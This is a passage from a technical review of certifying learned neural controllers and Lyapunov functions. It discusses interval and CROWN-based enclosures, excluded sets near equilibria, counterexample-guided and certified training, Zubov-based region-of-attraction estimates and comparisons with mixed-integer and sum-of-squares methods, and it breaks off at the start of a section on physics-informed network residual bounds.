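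The contraction condition is also harder to enclose, because it requires a whole matrix to have no positive eigenvalue after symmetrisation. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) encloses each entry of the matrix in an interval and then checks selected corner cases. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, this takes 1,024 corners, compared with over $10^{30}$ for every combination of entries. The dependency problem arises again here. In a one-dimensional example, the textbook form of the condition gives the interval $[-5.75, 1.5]$, which is inconclusive, while an equivalent form that combines related terms before multiplying gives $[-5, 0]$, which proves contraction.

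## The equilibrium, where the inequality has no slack

The enclosure proofs of decrease so far have all excluded a neighbourhood of the origin. Since $V$ doesn't change at the equilibrium, any sound enclosure of its rate of change on a box that touches the origin must contain zero. The stability theorem doesn't require strict decrease at that point, but a box cannot exclude a single point. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, notes that, in practice, states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium keep appearing as possible counterexamples.

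### Why splitting doesn't help

Take $\dot x = x - 2\tanh x$ with $V = x^2/2$ again, this time on $[0,\delta]$. Interval arithmetic puts $x^2$ in $[0,\delta^2]$ and $2x\tanh x$ in $[0, 2\delta\tanh\delta]$, so

$$\dot V \in [-2\delta\tanh\delta,\; \delta^2].$$

The upper end is positive for every $\delta > 0$. Halving the box divides this bound by four, but near the origin $\dot V$ is about $-x^2$, which shrinks just as fast. Intervals work on slices $[a,b]$ away from zero, as long as $b$ is less than about $\sqrt2\,a$. Around 40 well-chosen slices cover everything from $10^{-6}$ to 1, but no finite number of them reaches zero.

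Linear bounds fail too, however tight they are. A linear upper bound on $\dot V$ must be at least zero at $x = 0$. To prove a decrease at every $x$ in $(0,\delta]$, it must equal zero at $x = 0$ and slope downwards. But $\dot V$ has zero slope at the origin, so it lies above any such line near the origin.

A quadratic bound does work. The secant of tanh on $[0,\delta]$ passes through the origin, so $\tanh x \ge \frac{\tanh\delta}{\delta}x$, and

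$$\dot V = x(x - 2\tanh x) \;\le\; -\Big(\frac{2\tanh\delta}{\delta} - 1\Big)x^2.$$

For $\delta = 1$ this gives $\dot V \le -0.523x^2$, which is negative for every $x$ in $(0,1]$ and, by symmetry, in $[-1,0)$. The coefficient of $-x^2$ stays positive until $\delta \approx 1.915$, where the closed loop has its next equilibrium. The bound works because it goes to zero at the same rate as $\dot V$ as $x \to 0$.

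With a neural $V$, the decrease condition may also actually fail near the origin. Suppose training produces $V = (x-0.01)^2/2$, whose minimum is slightly away from the origin. Then $\dot V = (x-0.01)(x-2\tanh x)$, which is positive for $x$ between 0 and 0.01. Subtracting the constant $V(0)$ doesn't fix this, because $V$ still has a nonzero slope at the origin.

### Tolerances and excluded sets

The simplest remedy is to weaken the inequality. The introductory example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues requires only that $V(g(x)) - V(x) < \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ in the code. With this tolerance, splitting can finish. In the continuous-time example, the bound $\delta^2$ drops below $10^{-6}$ once $\delta$ is below 0.001.

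The weakened inequality alone proves very little, since a system that never moves satisfies it. The tutorial's code is safer than its formula because it includes a rate $\kappa = 0.1$, so its condition is $V(g(x)) < 0.9\,V(x) + 10^{-6}$. This has the same form as the inequality for a small disturbance, so $V$ is at most $10^{-5}$ in the limit if trajectories stay in the box. For $V = |x|^2/2$, this bound corresponds to a distance of about 0.0045 from the equilibrium.

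Many verifiers exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the check. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) excludes a ball to avoid numbers too small for the computer to represent. With dReal, the solver's precision $\delta$ limits how small the ball can be. In the example, every state within about $\sqrt\delta$ of the origin satisfies the loosened constraint $\dot V \ge -\delta$, so a precision of $10^{-4}$ requires a ball of radius at least about 0.01.

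The shape of the excluded set affects the strength of the guarantee. Li and colleagues (2025) exclude a sublevel set $V \le c_1$, which no trajectory leaves once it has entered. A rectangle gives a weaker guarantee because $V$ may rise inside it, so the state can leave again. If $V = 100x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and the excluded set is the square where both coordinates are at most 0.01 in absolute value, then $V$ reaches 0.0101 at the corners, and the sublevel set at that height extends to $x_2 \approx 0.1$. A trajectory may therefore repeatedly leave the square and reach values of $x_2$ about ten times the square's limit. In discrete time, a single step from inside the square could go further still unless the step length is also bounded.

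A proof that excludes a set around the equilibrium shows at best practical stability, meaning that trajectories reach a small set of known size and stay there. Asymptotic stability requires trajectories to converge to the equilibrium itself, and to stay arbitrarily close to it if they start close enough. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that their excluded ball leaves asymptotic stability unproved, but their proposition about the region of attraction assumes decrease at every state except the origin, including the states in that ball. Their experiments therefore don't, strictly speaking, certify regions of attraction. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) make a similar objection to an earlier architecture for high-dimensional systems.

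### A quadratic certificate from the linearised system

Close to the equilibrium, a smooth closed loop is nearly linear, and linear systems have Lyapunov functions that we can compute exactly. Write the closed loop as $\dot x = Ax + h(x)$, where $A$ is the matrix of first derivatives at the origin and the remainder $h$ has zero value and zero derivatives there. Suppose every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part (such a matrix is called Hurwitz). Then for any positive definite $Q$, the equation $A^\top P + PA = -Q$ has a positive definite solution $P$. With $V_{\text{loc}} = x^\top P x$,

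$$\dot V_{\text{loc}} = -x^\top Q x + 2x^\top P h(x).$$

The first term is quadratic in the distance from the origin and the second is at most cubic, so the first dominates close in. Hu and colleagues work out how close. Let $H_i$ bound the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the $i$-th component of the closed loop on a ball. Taylor's theorem gives $|h_i(x)| \le \tfrac12 H_i|x|^2$, and therefore

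$$\dot V_{\text{loc}} \le -\big(\lambda_{\min}(Q) - K|x|\big)\,|x|^2, \qquad K = \sum_i |P_i|\,H_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the $i$-th row of $P$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue.

The neural $V$ brings trajectories into an excluded ball of radius $\sigma$, and $V_{\text{loc}}$ then has to take them to the origin. The ball must therefore fit inside a sublevel set of $V_{\text{loc}}$, which in turn must lie within the radius $r$ where $V_{\text{loc}}$ decreases. This holds if

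$$\sigma < r\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(P)/\lambda_{\max}(P)}.$$

The Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time is a common test case: $\dot x_1 = -x_2$, $\dot x_2 = x_1 - (1-x_1^2)x_2$. With $Q$ the identity matrix, the equation gives

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is also the matrix in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023). The only nonlinear term is $x_1^2x_2$. On the ball of radius 0.5 its Hessian has norm at most 1.16, so $K \approx 1.29$ and $K|x|$ stays below 0.65. $V_{\text{loc}}$ therefore decreases on the whole ball except at the origin. The eigenvalues of $P$ are 0.69 and 1.81, so $\sigma$ can be as large as 0.3, and the neural $V$ never has to work closer in than that.

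A solver has trouble checking $2x^\top Ph(x) < x^\top Qx$ directly because both sides vanish at the origin, leaving no slack. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023), from Liu's group, avoids this problem with the mean value theorem, which bounds $|h(x)|$ by $|x|$ times the largest derivative of $h$ on the segment from the origin to $x$. It is therefore enough that $2\|P\|\,\|Dh(x)\| < \lambda_{\min}(Q)$ on a ball around the origin. At the origin this condition becomes $0 < \lambda_{\min}(Q)$, which does have slack.

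Hu and colleagues' version has two gaps. They take $H_i$ to be the largest value at a dense set of sampled states, which is not a sound bound. They also sample only the excluded ball but use the result out to the larger radius $r$. A sound enclosure of the second derivatives on the larger ball would close both gaps.

The method needs a Hurwitz $A$, so the equilibrium must be exponentially stable. The system $\dot x = -x^3$ converges but has $A = 0$, so the method does not apply to it. ReLU controllers need not be a problem, because the controller is affine on some ball around the origin if no neuron switches exactly there. In a network without bias terms, however, every neuron in the first layer switches at the origin, and there may be no single linearisation.

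### Building the local behaviour into the network

A network can also have the right shape near the origin whatever its weights. *Learning and Verifying Maximal Taylor-Neural Lyapunov functions* (Barreau and Bastianello, 2024) writes $V$ as $\tfrac12x^\top Px$ plus cubic terms such as $x_1^2x_2$, each multiplied by an output of a neural network. The cubic terms are negligible close to the origin. After each training step, a projection moves $P$ back to the set of matrices for which $\tfrac12x^\top Px$ is a Lyapunov function for the linearised system.

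This guarantees decrease on some neighbourhood of the equilibrium but doesn't give its size. The proposed certification still needs a separately computed inner region, and outside it the spacing of the sample points must shrink with the square of the region's size. Halving that size therefore takes 16 times as many points in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in six.

Training also weakens the guarantee by replacing $V$ with a smoothed absolute value, $V\tanh(V/\varepsilon)$, plus a small multiple of $|x|^2$. For very small $V$, the first term behaves like $V^2/\varepsilon$, so the carefully chosen $P$ drops out and, to leading order, only the multiple of $|x|^2$ remains, which need not decrease along trajectories.

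Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, multiplies instead of adding:

$$V(x) = V_p(x)\,e^{G(x)}, \qquad G(x) = N(x) - N(0),$$

where $N$ is an ordinary tanh network and $V_p$ is a local Lyapunov function that is already certified. In the one-dimensional example with $V_p = x^2/2$,

$$\dot V = e^{G(x)}\,x\,(x-2\tanh x)\,\big(1 + \tfrac12xG'(x)\big).$$

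The product $x(x-2\tanh x)$ is negative near the origin, so $\dot V$ is negative wherever the last bracket is positive. If $|G'| \le L$, then $\dot V$ is negative for every nonzero $x$ with $|x| < 2/L$, up to the next equilibrium. This holds for any weights, but the neighbourhood is small for a steep network, with radius 0.2 when $L = 10$.

The construction needs only the lowest-order part of the dynamics to be stable by itself, so it applies to systems without a Hurwitz linearisation, such as $\dot x = -x^3$. For verification, Liu divides out the factor that vanishes at the origin. In the example this means bounding $\dot V/V$, which tends to $-2$ there instead of zero. An explicit inequality covers an inner ball and dReal checks the rest, and together they prove convergence to the origin itself. This requires finding and certifying $V_p$ first.

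### Bounding second derivatives on an inner ball

An ordinary smooth network can also be certified all the way to the origin, without a second Lyapunov function. The first step is a bias correction, which Liu credits to *On Strict Verification of Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2025). It replaces the trained network $\hat V$ by

$$\hat V(x) - \nabla\hat V(0)\cdot x - \hat V(0),$$

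which has zero value and zero gradient at the origin. Applied to the off-centre function $(x-0.01)^2/2$, it returns exactly $x^2/2$.

Next, choose a target rate of decrease $\omega(x)$, for example $|x|^2$, and let $r = \dot V + \omega$ be the amount by which $V$ misses the target. If $r(x) \le \varepsilon\,\omega(x)$ for some $\varepsilon < 1$, then $\dot V \le -(1-\varepsilon)\,\omega$, and $V$ decreases at every state except the origin. (A two-sided version of this condition also bounds the error of $V$ as the solution of an equation.)

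Near the origin the proof goes through the Hessian of $r$. The value $r(0)$ is zero because the dynamics and $\omega$ both vanish there. The gradient of $r$ at the origin is zero too, because every term in it contains the dynamics, the gradient of $V$ or the gradient of $\omega$, and all three are zero. Taylor's formula then has only its last term left:

$$r(x) = \int_0^1 (1-t)\; x^\top\nabla^2r(tx)\,x\;dt.$$

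The weight $1-t$ integrates to $\tfrac12$, so if the Hessian of $r$ has norm at most $M$ on a ball, then $|r(x)| \le \tfrac12M|x|^2$ there. If also $\omega(x) \ge \alpha|x|^2$ on the ball, then proving $M \le 2\varepsilon\alpha$ is enough to show $r \le \varepsilon\omega$ there. Both sides of $r \le \varepsilon\omega$ vanish at the origin, but $2\varepsilon\alpha$ is a fixed positive number, so for a well-trained network the Hessian bound holds with slack and an ordinary enclosure can prove it. Outside the ball, the verifier checks $r \le \varepsilon\omega$ directly.

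The one-dimensional example is simple enough to apply the argument to $\dot V$ itself. With $s = 1-\tanh^2x$,

$$\dot V'' = 2 - 4s + 4s\,x\tanh x.$$

On $[-0.5,0.5]$, plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of $-0.22$, so $\dot V \le -0.11x^2$. This single evaluation covers the region that no amount of splitting could certify before. Interval arithmetic had already certified $[0.5,1]$ in four pieces, and $[-1,-0.5]$ follows by symmetry, so $V$ decreases on all of $[-1,1]$ except at the origin.

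A small inner ball leaves the outer check with little slack near the ball's edge, while a large one makes the Hessian harder to bound. For a pendulum, Liu found a radius of 0.1 to be a good compromise. The Hessian of $r$ contains third derivatives of the network, and enclosures get looser with each derivative. This matters less near the equilibrium, because the third derivatives are multiplied by the dynamics, which are small there. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) derive explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives for a class of Lipschitz networks and use them to speed up branch-and-bound.

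Like the quadratic certificate, the method needs exponential stability, and it needs a network with second derivatives, which rules out a ReLU $V$.

### Is a tiny excluded set good enough?

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that excluding a small enough set "suffices for most practical needs". In their tutorial, they add that the theorem "essentially proves" a region of attraction because the inner set is small.

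There is a good case for leaving a small neighborhood of the equilibrium out of the check. For example, the origin of $\dot x = 10^{-6}x - x^3$ is unstable, but with $V = x^2/2$ a verifier can certify decrease everywhere beyond $|x| = 0.001$. Trajectories then settle at $\pm0.001$ instead of 0. If $x$ is the angle of a pendulum in radians, the rod leans by about 0.06 degrees. Sensor noise would usually hide that, and a real machine never comes exactly to rest.

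But a check that excludes a small ball around the origin can easily miss a mistake there. Li and colleagues report that two earlier methods, the 2019 one by Chang and colleagues and a later one by Wang and Fazlyab, don't ensure that the controller gives the right output at the origin. If the output is wrong, the origin isn't an equilibrium, and the claimed convergence to it is false. Subtracting the controller network's output at the origin fixes this, because the closed loop is then at rest there for any weights.

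The theorem also does not guarantee that the inner set is small. For a quadrotor with six state variables, Li and colleagues could formally verify only the thin band between $V = 0.2$ and $V = 0.2 + 10^{-5}$. This proves that trajectories starting in the set $V \le 0.2$ never leave it, and they describe the result as invariance only. Because the same theorem covers both this case and a negligible inner set, a reader needs to know the inner set's size in physical units and in every coordinate.

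Exclusion is therefore enough for a claim such as "the pendulum ends up within 0.1 degrees of upright", provided that the excluded set is a sublevel set, but not for a claim about a region of attraction. There is also little reason to settle for exclusion in smooth systems with two or three state variables, since Liu certified the pendulum all the way to the origin in about two minutes. The argument for exclusion is stronger in higher dimensions, where first derivatives are already difficult for verifiers.

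## Certified learned controllers: training methods and results

The proofs so far have taken the controller and $V$ as given, but both are learned. Training on randomly sampled states rarely yields a pair that passes verification, because small violations of the Lyapunov conditions remain between the samples. The two main remedies are to search for these violations and train on the states where they occur, and to train on the bounds that the enclosure computes.

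### Searching for violations and retraining

Counterexample-guided training runs in a loop:

1. With the networks fixed, search for states where the decrease condition fails. The usual tool is projected gradient ascent. It starts from many random states, moves each one repeatedly in a direction that raises $\dot V$, and puts any state that leaves the box back on its edge.
2. Add the violating states to the training data and retrain both networks, with a loss that penalises positive $\dot V$.
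3. When the search finds nothing, run the verifier. If it returns a violation that the search missed, go back to step 2.

In the earlier example of $\dot x = x + u$ with $V = x^2/2$ on $[0.5,1]$, suppose training chooses the gain $k$ in $u = -k\tanh x$ and has reached $k = 1.2$. Then $\dot V = x^2 - 1.2x\tanh x$, which is positive for $x$ above 0.79. A search that moves uphill on $\dot V$ from a starting point above 0.543 reaches $x = 1$, where it finds a violation with $\dot V = 0.086$. If it starts below 0.543, it ends at $x = 0.5$, where $\dot V = -0.027$, and finds no violation. More starting points make a miss less likely, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists.

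Retraining on $x = 1$ raises $k$ until $\dot V$ is negative there, which happens at about 1.313. The claim is then true on the whole interval, so a loss that penalises only positive $\dot V$ is zero and $k$ stops increasing. At $k = 1.32$ the slack at $x = 1$ is 0.005, and interval arithmetic needs boxes narrower than about 0.0034 near that state. At $k = 2$, boxes of width 0.125 were enough. Training for a margin therefore reduces the computation needed for the later proof. Hu and colleagues require $\dot V \le -\varepsilon|x|^2$ instead of $\dot V < 0$. They warn that a large $\varepsilon$ forces aggressive control, while one below dReal's precision can stall the solver.

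Their method, from August 2026, applies the whole loop to systems whose equations are only partly known. They assume the dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions, such as $x_1x_3$ or $\sin x_1$, and compute the weights from measurements. They first train $V$ to resemble a multiple of $|x|^2$, because joint training from random weights can fail. They start 30 percent of the searches at the edge of the small excluded ball, where dReal has the most trouble. In one experiment they add a particle swarm search, which needs no gradients and so can make progress where tanh is flat. When dReal returns a suspect box, they sample states around it and keep only those that are real violations.

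They tested it on three systems:

- The Lorenz system has three state variables and behaves chaotically without control. With 300 measurements and networks of 80 hidden neurons, dReal proved the conditions on the box $[-1,1]^3$ outside a ball of radius 0.1. That box is small for this system, whose other two equilibria lie at $x_1 \approx \pm8.5$.
- A magnetically levitated ball also has three state variables. A final tanh layer keeps the voltage within its limits for any weights, so nobody has to verify the limits separately.
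- For a pendulum, the measured rates of change contain errors of up to 0.01, and many sets of weights fit the data. The proof has to cover all of them.

To cover every model that fits the pendulum data, Hu and colleagues strengthen the decrease condition to

$$2\,\nabla V\cdot\hat g + \alpha\,|\Delta^\top\nabla V|^2 + \tfrac1\alpha|w|^2 < 0.$$

Here $\hat g$ is the fitted closed loop, $\Delta$ bounds the total measurement error, and $w$ is a vector, computed from the data, that measures how strongly the errors affect the fitted dynamics at the current state. The two extra terms come from the inequality $2|pq| \le \alpha p^2 + q^2/\alpha$, and their sum bounds any effect the errors could have. Training tunes $\alpha$ along with the networks. Fifty measurements were enough for certification, which also succeeded with 1,000. More measurements don't necessarily help, because the assumed bound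 on the total error grows with their number.

### Putting the enclosure in the loss

Certified training replaces the value of $\dot V$ at sampled states in the loss with a computed upper bound on $\dot V$ over each box in the training set. When the loss reaches zero, the bound is at or below the target on every box, which already proves the decrease condition on those boxes. Gradient descent can lower the bound directly because interval arithmetic and CROWN consist of elementary operations that software can differentiate.

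In the one-dimensional example, the interval upper bound over $[0.5,1]$ is $1 - 0.231k$. Gradient descent raises $k$ until the bound reaches zero at $k = 4.33$, more than three times the gain that stability requires. Splitting the box into halves lowers the required $k$ to 2.43, and splitting it into quarters lowers it to 1.69. A loose bound therefore increases control effort as well as computing time. If the motor can't supply a gain of 4.33, training on the undivided box fails even though good controllers exist.

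Shi, Hsieh and Zhang therefore combine certified training with branch-and-bound in CT-BaB, which trains on a collection of boxes and splits the hardest ones during training. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on Zubov sampling, ran CT-BaB five times on each of several systems. They also ran the counterexample-guided method of *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. CT-BaB produced larger regions on five of the seven systems that both methods cover, with 19 times the volume on a planar quadrotor, and smaller regions on two path-tracking problems. It didn't succeed more often than the other method on any of the seven. On a cart-pole, which the other method doesn't cover, one CT-BaB run in five succeeded.

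Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a contracting controller for a ten-state quadrotor this way in March 2026. Their loss adds two penalties, both computed from CROWN bounds over a box. One is zero when the contraction condition holds throughout the box, and the other keeps the learned metric from stretching distances too much. Training starts on the target region shrunk to 1 percent of its size, and the region grows by one percentage point each time the loss reaches zero. They cut each region into 100 pieces along the roll and pitch angles. The run took 644 seconds on a desktop with a consumer graphics card.

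The final region extends 10 metres in position and 5 metres per second in velocity in every direction, with tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Inside it, the controller pulls trajectories together at a rate of 0.1 per second. The guarantee for following a planned path covers much less, because a whole tube around the path has to stay inside the region. If the tube is calculated using only the general limits that training places on the metric, a vehicle following a level path has to start within about 0.056 of it, measured across all ten states together in metres, metres per second and radians. A more careful calculation could improve this figure. In simulation, vehicles starting throughout the region converged to the path, though some left the region on the way. The method doesn't yet enforce limits on the control input.

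### The Zubov equation as a training target

An ordinary Lyapunov function certifies some region but gives no sign of how much larger the true region of attraction is. Zubov's theorem closes this gap by asking for more. Suppose that $W$ is zero at the origin, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a region, tends to 1 at the region's boundary, and satisfies

$$\nabla W(x)\cdot g(x) = -a\,(1-W(x))(1+W(x))\,|x|^p$$

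for constants $a, p > 0$. Then the region is exactly the region of attraction. (The general theorem allows other right-hand sides.) The solution has an explicit form,

$$W(x) = \tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty |x(t)|^p\,dt\Big),$$

where $x(t)$ is the trajectory from $x$. The integral measures how far the trajectory strays from the origin and for how long. It grows without limit as the starting state nears the boundary, and tanh turns infinity into 1.

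For example, $\dot x = -x + x^3$ converges to 0 from every state in $(-1,1)$ and from nowhere else. With $a = 1$ and $p = 2$, the integral is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-x^2)$, so

$$W(x) = \frac{x^2}{2-x^2}.$$

This reaches 1 exactly at $x = \pm1$. The set where $W < 0.9$ covers 97 percent of the region. The function $x^2$ also decreases along trajectories in $(-1,1)$, but its values do not identify the boundary.

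Li and colleagues use the equation as a training target, with a network $V$ whose final sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared mismatch in the equation, as for a PINN, and also fits $V$ to the integral formula. Simulating every trajectory to convergence would take too long, so they simulate a short time $T$ and let the network supply the rest:

$$W(x) = \tanh\Big(a\int_0^T |x(t)|^p\,dt + \tanh^{-1}W(x(T))\Big).$$

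Fifty steps of a millisecond each are often enough. The controller meanwhile trains to make $V$ fall as fast as possible.

Choosing where to sample is harder in high dimensions. On the cart-pole, the region fills so little of the training box that nearly all random samples land outside it. Training only on samples from outside tends to shrink the region towards the origin, while training only on samples from inside does not push it to grow. Because $V$ estimates the region, Li and colleagues can use gradient steps to collect one batch of states with $V$ below a level $c$ just under 1 and another with $V$ as close to 1 as possible.

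The training procedure also periodically simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region, keeps those that converge, and expands the training box to contain every state they visit. For the double integrator, a mass pushed by a bounded force, the box grew from 1 to 27.6 in position and from 1 to 9.6 in velocity.

A second stage then removes the remaining violations. Its search maximises

$$\min\big(\dot V(x),\; V(x)-c',\; c-V(x)\big),$$

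which is positive only if $V$ rises at $x$ and $x$ lies between the levels $c'$ and $c$. (The lower level cuts out the neighbourhood of the equilibrium.) Retraining uses a list of the worst violations found so far, plus a penalty that stops $V$ from changing much at the origin or at the edge of the box.

Some violations usually remain near the two levels. Earlier work found provable levels by bisection, with a full verification run at each attempt. Li and colleagues instead adjust the levels during a single run. When the search finds a violation inside the box with the worst bound, the program raises the lower level or reduces the upper one just enough to exclude it. This only removes states from the claim, so every box already proved stays proved.

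### Regions and running times

The table gives mean volumes over the runs, with the best earlier method for comparison, and example verification times. Volumes are in the natural units of each system's state.

| System (state variables) | Best earlier volume | Li and colleagues | Ratio | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (2) | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Van der Pol (2) | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
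| Pendulum, weak motor (2) | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Path tracking, tight limit (2) | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Path tracking, loose limit (2) | 24.1 | 122 | 5.1 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | no result | 76,443 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft (6) | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383 | – | not proved |
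| Planar quadrotor (6) | 44.5 | 6,640,000 | 149,000 | – | not proved |
| Ducted fan (6) | none | 43,100 | – | – | not proved |
| Full quadrotor (12) | none | $1.17\cdot10^9$ | – | – | not proved |

The gain in volume is 5 to 150,000 times according to the abstract, but it is under 3 times on two of the planar systems. The largest gain is for a system without a full proof. The evidence for the regions of the three six-state systems is that a strong gradient search found no violation. The planar quadrotor's only formal proof, the invariance result for a smaller set, took 58 hours.

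Volume ratios also make gains look larger in higher dimensions. In six dimensions, a factor of 149,000 corresponds to stretching a region about 7 times in every direction. By the same measure, the cart-pole's region is about 4 times as wide as the earlier one, and the take-off aircraft's is under 3 times as wide. These gains are still large, but they partly reflect the growing box, since the earlier methods used fixed boxes that their regions could not extend beyond. Those methods also treat time as discrete.

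Conversely, volume percentages can make small excluded sets seem narrower than they are. For the cart-pole, the proof excludes a set around the equilibrium that takes up 0.003 percent of the region's volume. If this set had the same shape as the region, it would be 7 percent as wide.

In the paper's timings, α,β-CROWN is about 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, although the paper reports 40 to 10,000. The speedup is about 10,000 for the Van der Pol system and 30 to 434 for the other five. α,β-CROWN takes three or four seconds to verify each two-state system and 21 hours to verify the cart-pole, for which dReal couldn't complete a proof.

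Training is much less of an obstacle, taking 15 to 51 minutes for the two-state systems, about two hours for the cart-pole and about five hours for the six-state systems. Every run passed the level of checking possible for its system.

Li and colleagues tested their design choices on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. When they replaced Zubov sampling with random sampling, every run failed, even when judged only by simulated trajectories. The same happened when they skipped the first stage and used only counterexample training. With the first stage alone, all sampled trajectories converged, but the search for violations found some for every controller. So, at least in these two systems, the first stage finds a working controller and counterexample training makes $V$ provable.

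The second stage stops working for the full twelve-dimensional quadrotor. Longer searches kept finding new violations of the decrease condition, even after extended retraining. More than a million simulated trajectories converged, which is good evidence for the controller but little evidence that $V$ satisfies the decrease condition.

### Mixed-integer and sum-of-squares methods

Mixed-integer programming handles a ReLU network without relaxing it. For a neuron with input $y \in [\ell,u]$, where $\ell < 0 < u$, the program introduces a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1 and writes

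$$y = z - s, \qquad 0 \le z \le u\,a, \qquad 0 \le s \le -\ell(1-a).$$

If $a = 1$, then $s = 0$ and $z = y$. If $a = 0$, then $z = 0$ and $y$ can't be positive. In both cases, $z = \max(0,y)$ exactly. An optimiser then maximises the change in $V$ over each cell of the region, and a negative maximum proves decrease there. The encoding works only for piecewise-linear networks, and the number of combinations of zeros and ones can double with each undecided neuron.

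Ledesma Martin and Pauli (November 2026) apply this approach in discrete time and use α,β-CROWN to compute linear bounds on the dynamics. Their controllers have 177 parameters and their neural Lyapunov functions about 330. They first train the controller to imitate a standard linear controller, then fit $V$ to it, and then train both together on counterexamples. They compare PLNets, whose values lie between two multiples of $|x|^2$ by construction, with convex networks, ordinary networks and a plain quadratic $V$. After each proof, they try to extend the verified box ring by ring without retraining.

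PLNets did best on the pendulum. Their certified regions had a mean area of 821 after expansion, compared with 324 for the quadratic, and all five runs passed verification at the first attempt. On path tracking the quadratic did better, with a mean area of 55.8 compared with 24.2 for PLNets, although PLNets had been slightly ahead before expansion. A simple $V$ seems to extrapolate better on that system. Tightening the limits on the PLNet made its regions rounder and often larger. When the upper constant $\nu$ was lowered from 16 to 1, the certified area for the pendulum rose from 232 to 1,511 in single runs.

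For a pendulum with the same torque limit relative to its weight, Li and colleagues report an area of 2,947. The comparison is loose because Ledesma Martin and Pauli work in discrete time and stop expanding at a box of area 3,600. But Ledesma Martin and Pauli's training and proof together took about four minutes on an ordinary desktop processor, while Li and colleagues' training took 51 minutes. Mixed-integer programming is a good choice for a small ReLU controller with two state variables. α,β-CROWN also switches to a mixed-integer formulation for some smaller networks.

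Sum-of-squares methods apply when the dynamics, the controller and $V$ are polynomials. They try to write $-\dot V$ as a sum of squares of polynomials, which can't be negative. The two-state system with $V = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$, used earlier to show that trajectories can leave a box, has such a proof:

$$-\dot V = \tfrac12x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 + \tfrac32(x_1-2x_2)^2.$$

Unlike enclosure methods, this one line proves decrease on the entire plane, right up to the equilibrium, with no boxes and no excluded set. Finding the squares is also a convex problem, so an optimiser can search for $V$ and its proof at the same time when the controller is fixed.

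Sum-of-squares methods are restricted to polynomials. Sines and cosines can be replaced by extra variables $s$ and $c$ with the constraint $s^2+c^2=1$, but a tanh network has no such substitute. The problem also grows quickly with degree. For twelve state variables and a $\dot V$ of degree six, the search involves a $455 \times 455$ matrix. In addition, some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares.

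In their tutorial, Li and colleagues say that mixed-integer and sum-of-squares methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. The structural limits they list are real, although they develop a competing tool. Enclosures are the most general of the three approaches, since they accept any formula made of supported operations, and they gain the most from parallel hardware. For a polynomial system with a polynomial controller, however, sum-of-squares methods are a sensible first choice.

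### Lyapunov benchmarks and Clip-and-Verify

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes two benchmarks from control. LSNC-ReLU, which has six inputs and 275 parameters, is a planar quadrotor problem like the one in the 2026 competition. Its creators trained the controller and $V$ with CT-BaB, and each task requires a proof on a random ring $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. The other, cersyve, covers neural certificates for control systems with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

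Only two of the seven tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, list LSNC-ReLU among their entries. The α,β-CROWN team proposed that benchmark, and its tool won the competition overall. Five tools entered the Cersyve benchmark, but one of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling and is not sound.

The α,β-CROWN team reports that Clip-and-Verify, a new technique, cuts both problem size and total running time by over 50 percent when verifying neural Lyapunov functions. Ordinary branch-and-bound uses only the worst value of a linear bound on a box, while Clip-and-Verify also uses the bound to discard the part of the box where it already proves the claim.

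The one-dimensional example with $k = 2$ shows the gain. The badly chosen McCormick bound on $[0.5,1]$ was

$$\dot V \le 0.698 - 1.221x.$$

The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.087, so the box fails, but the right-hand side is negative for every $x$ above 0.572, which verifies 86 percent of the interval. Clipping leaves only $[0.5,0.572]$ to bound again, whereas plain splitting would require new bounds on both halves.

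### The largest systems

These methods have produced certificates for systems with at most ten state variables, and neither of the two ten-state results certifies a region of attraction. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove contraction on a region that the quadrotor may leave, and Hyperlyve proves that $V$ decreases on a box for an epidemic model. The largest proofs of regions of attraction under learned controllers, setting aside the small excluded sets, cover six state variables in discrete time (the planar quadrotor) and four in continuous time (Li and colleagues' cart-pole).

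## Certified residual bounds for physics-informed networks

Certifying a residual bound for a PINN avoids two of the difficulties of certifying Lyapunov decrease. The domain of the differential equation is already a box, so there is no need to find an invariant set inside it. The claim also includes a tolerance, which leaves slack at every point if it exceeds the largest true residual. The main obstacle is the second derivatives in the residual, which loosen the enclosures and require more splitting.

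### Three conditions, three tolerances

Eiras and colleagues call a network $\hat u$ correct to within the tolerances $\delta_0$, $\delta_b$ and $\varepsilon$ if it satisfies three inequalities. For the Burgers equation with initial profile $u_0(x) = -\sin(\pi x)$, these are

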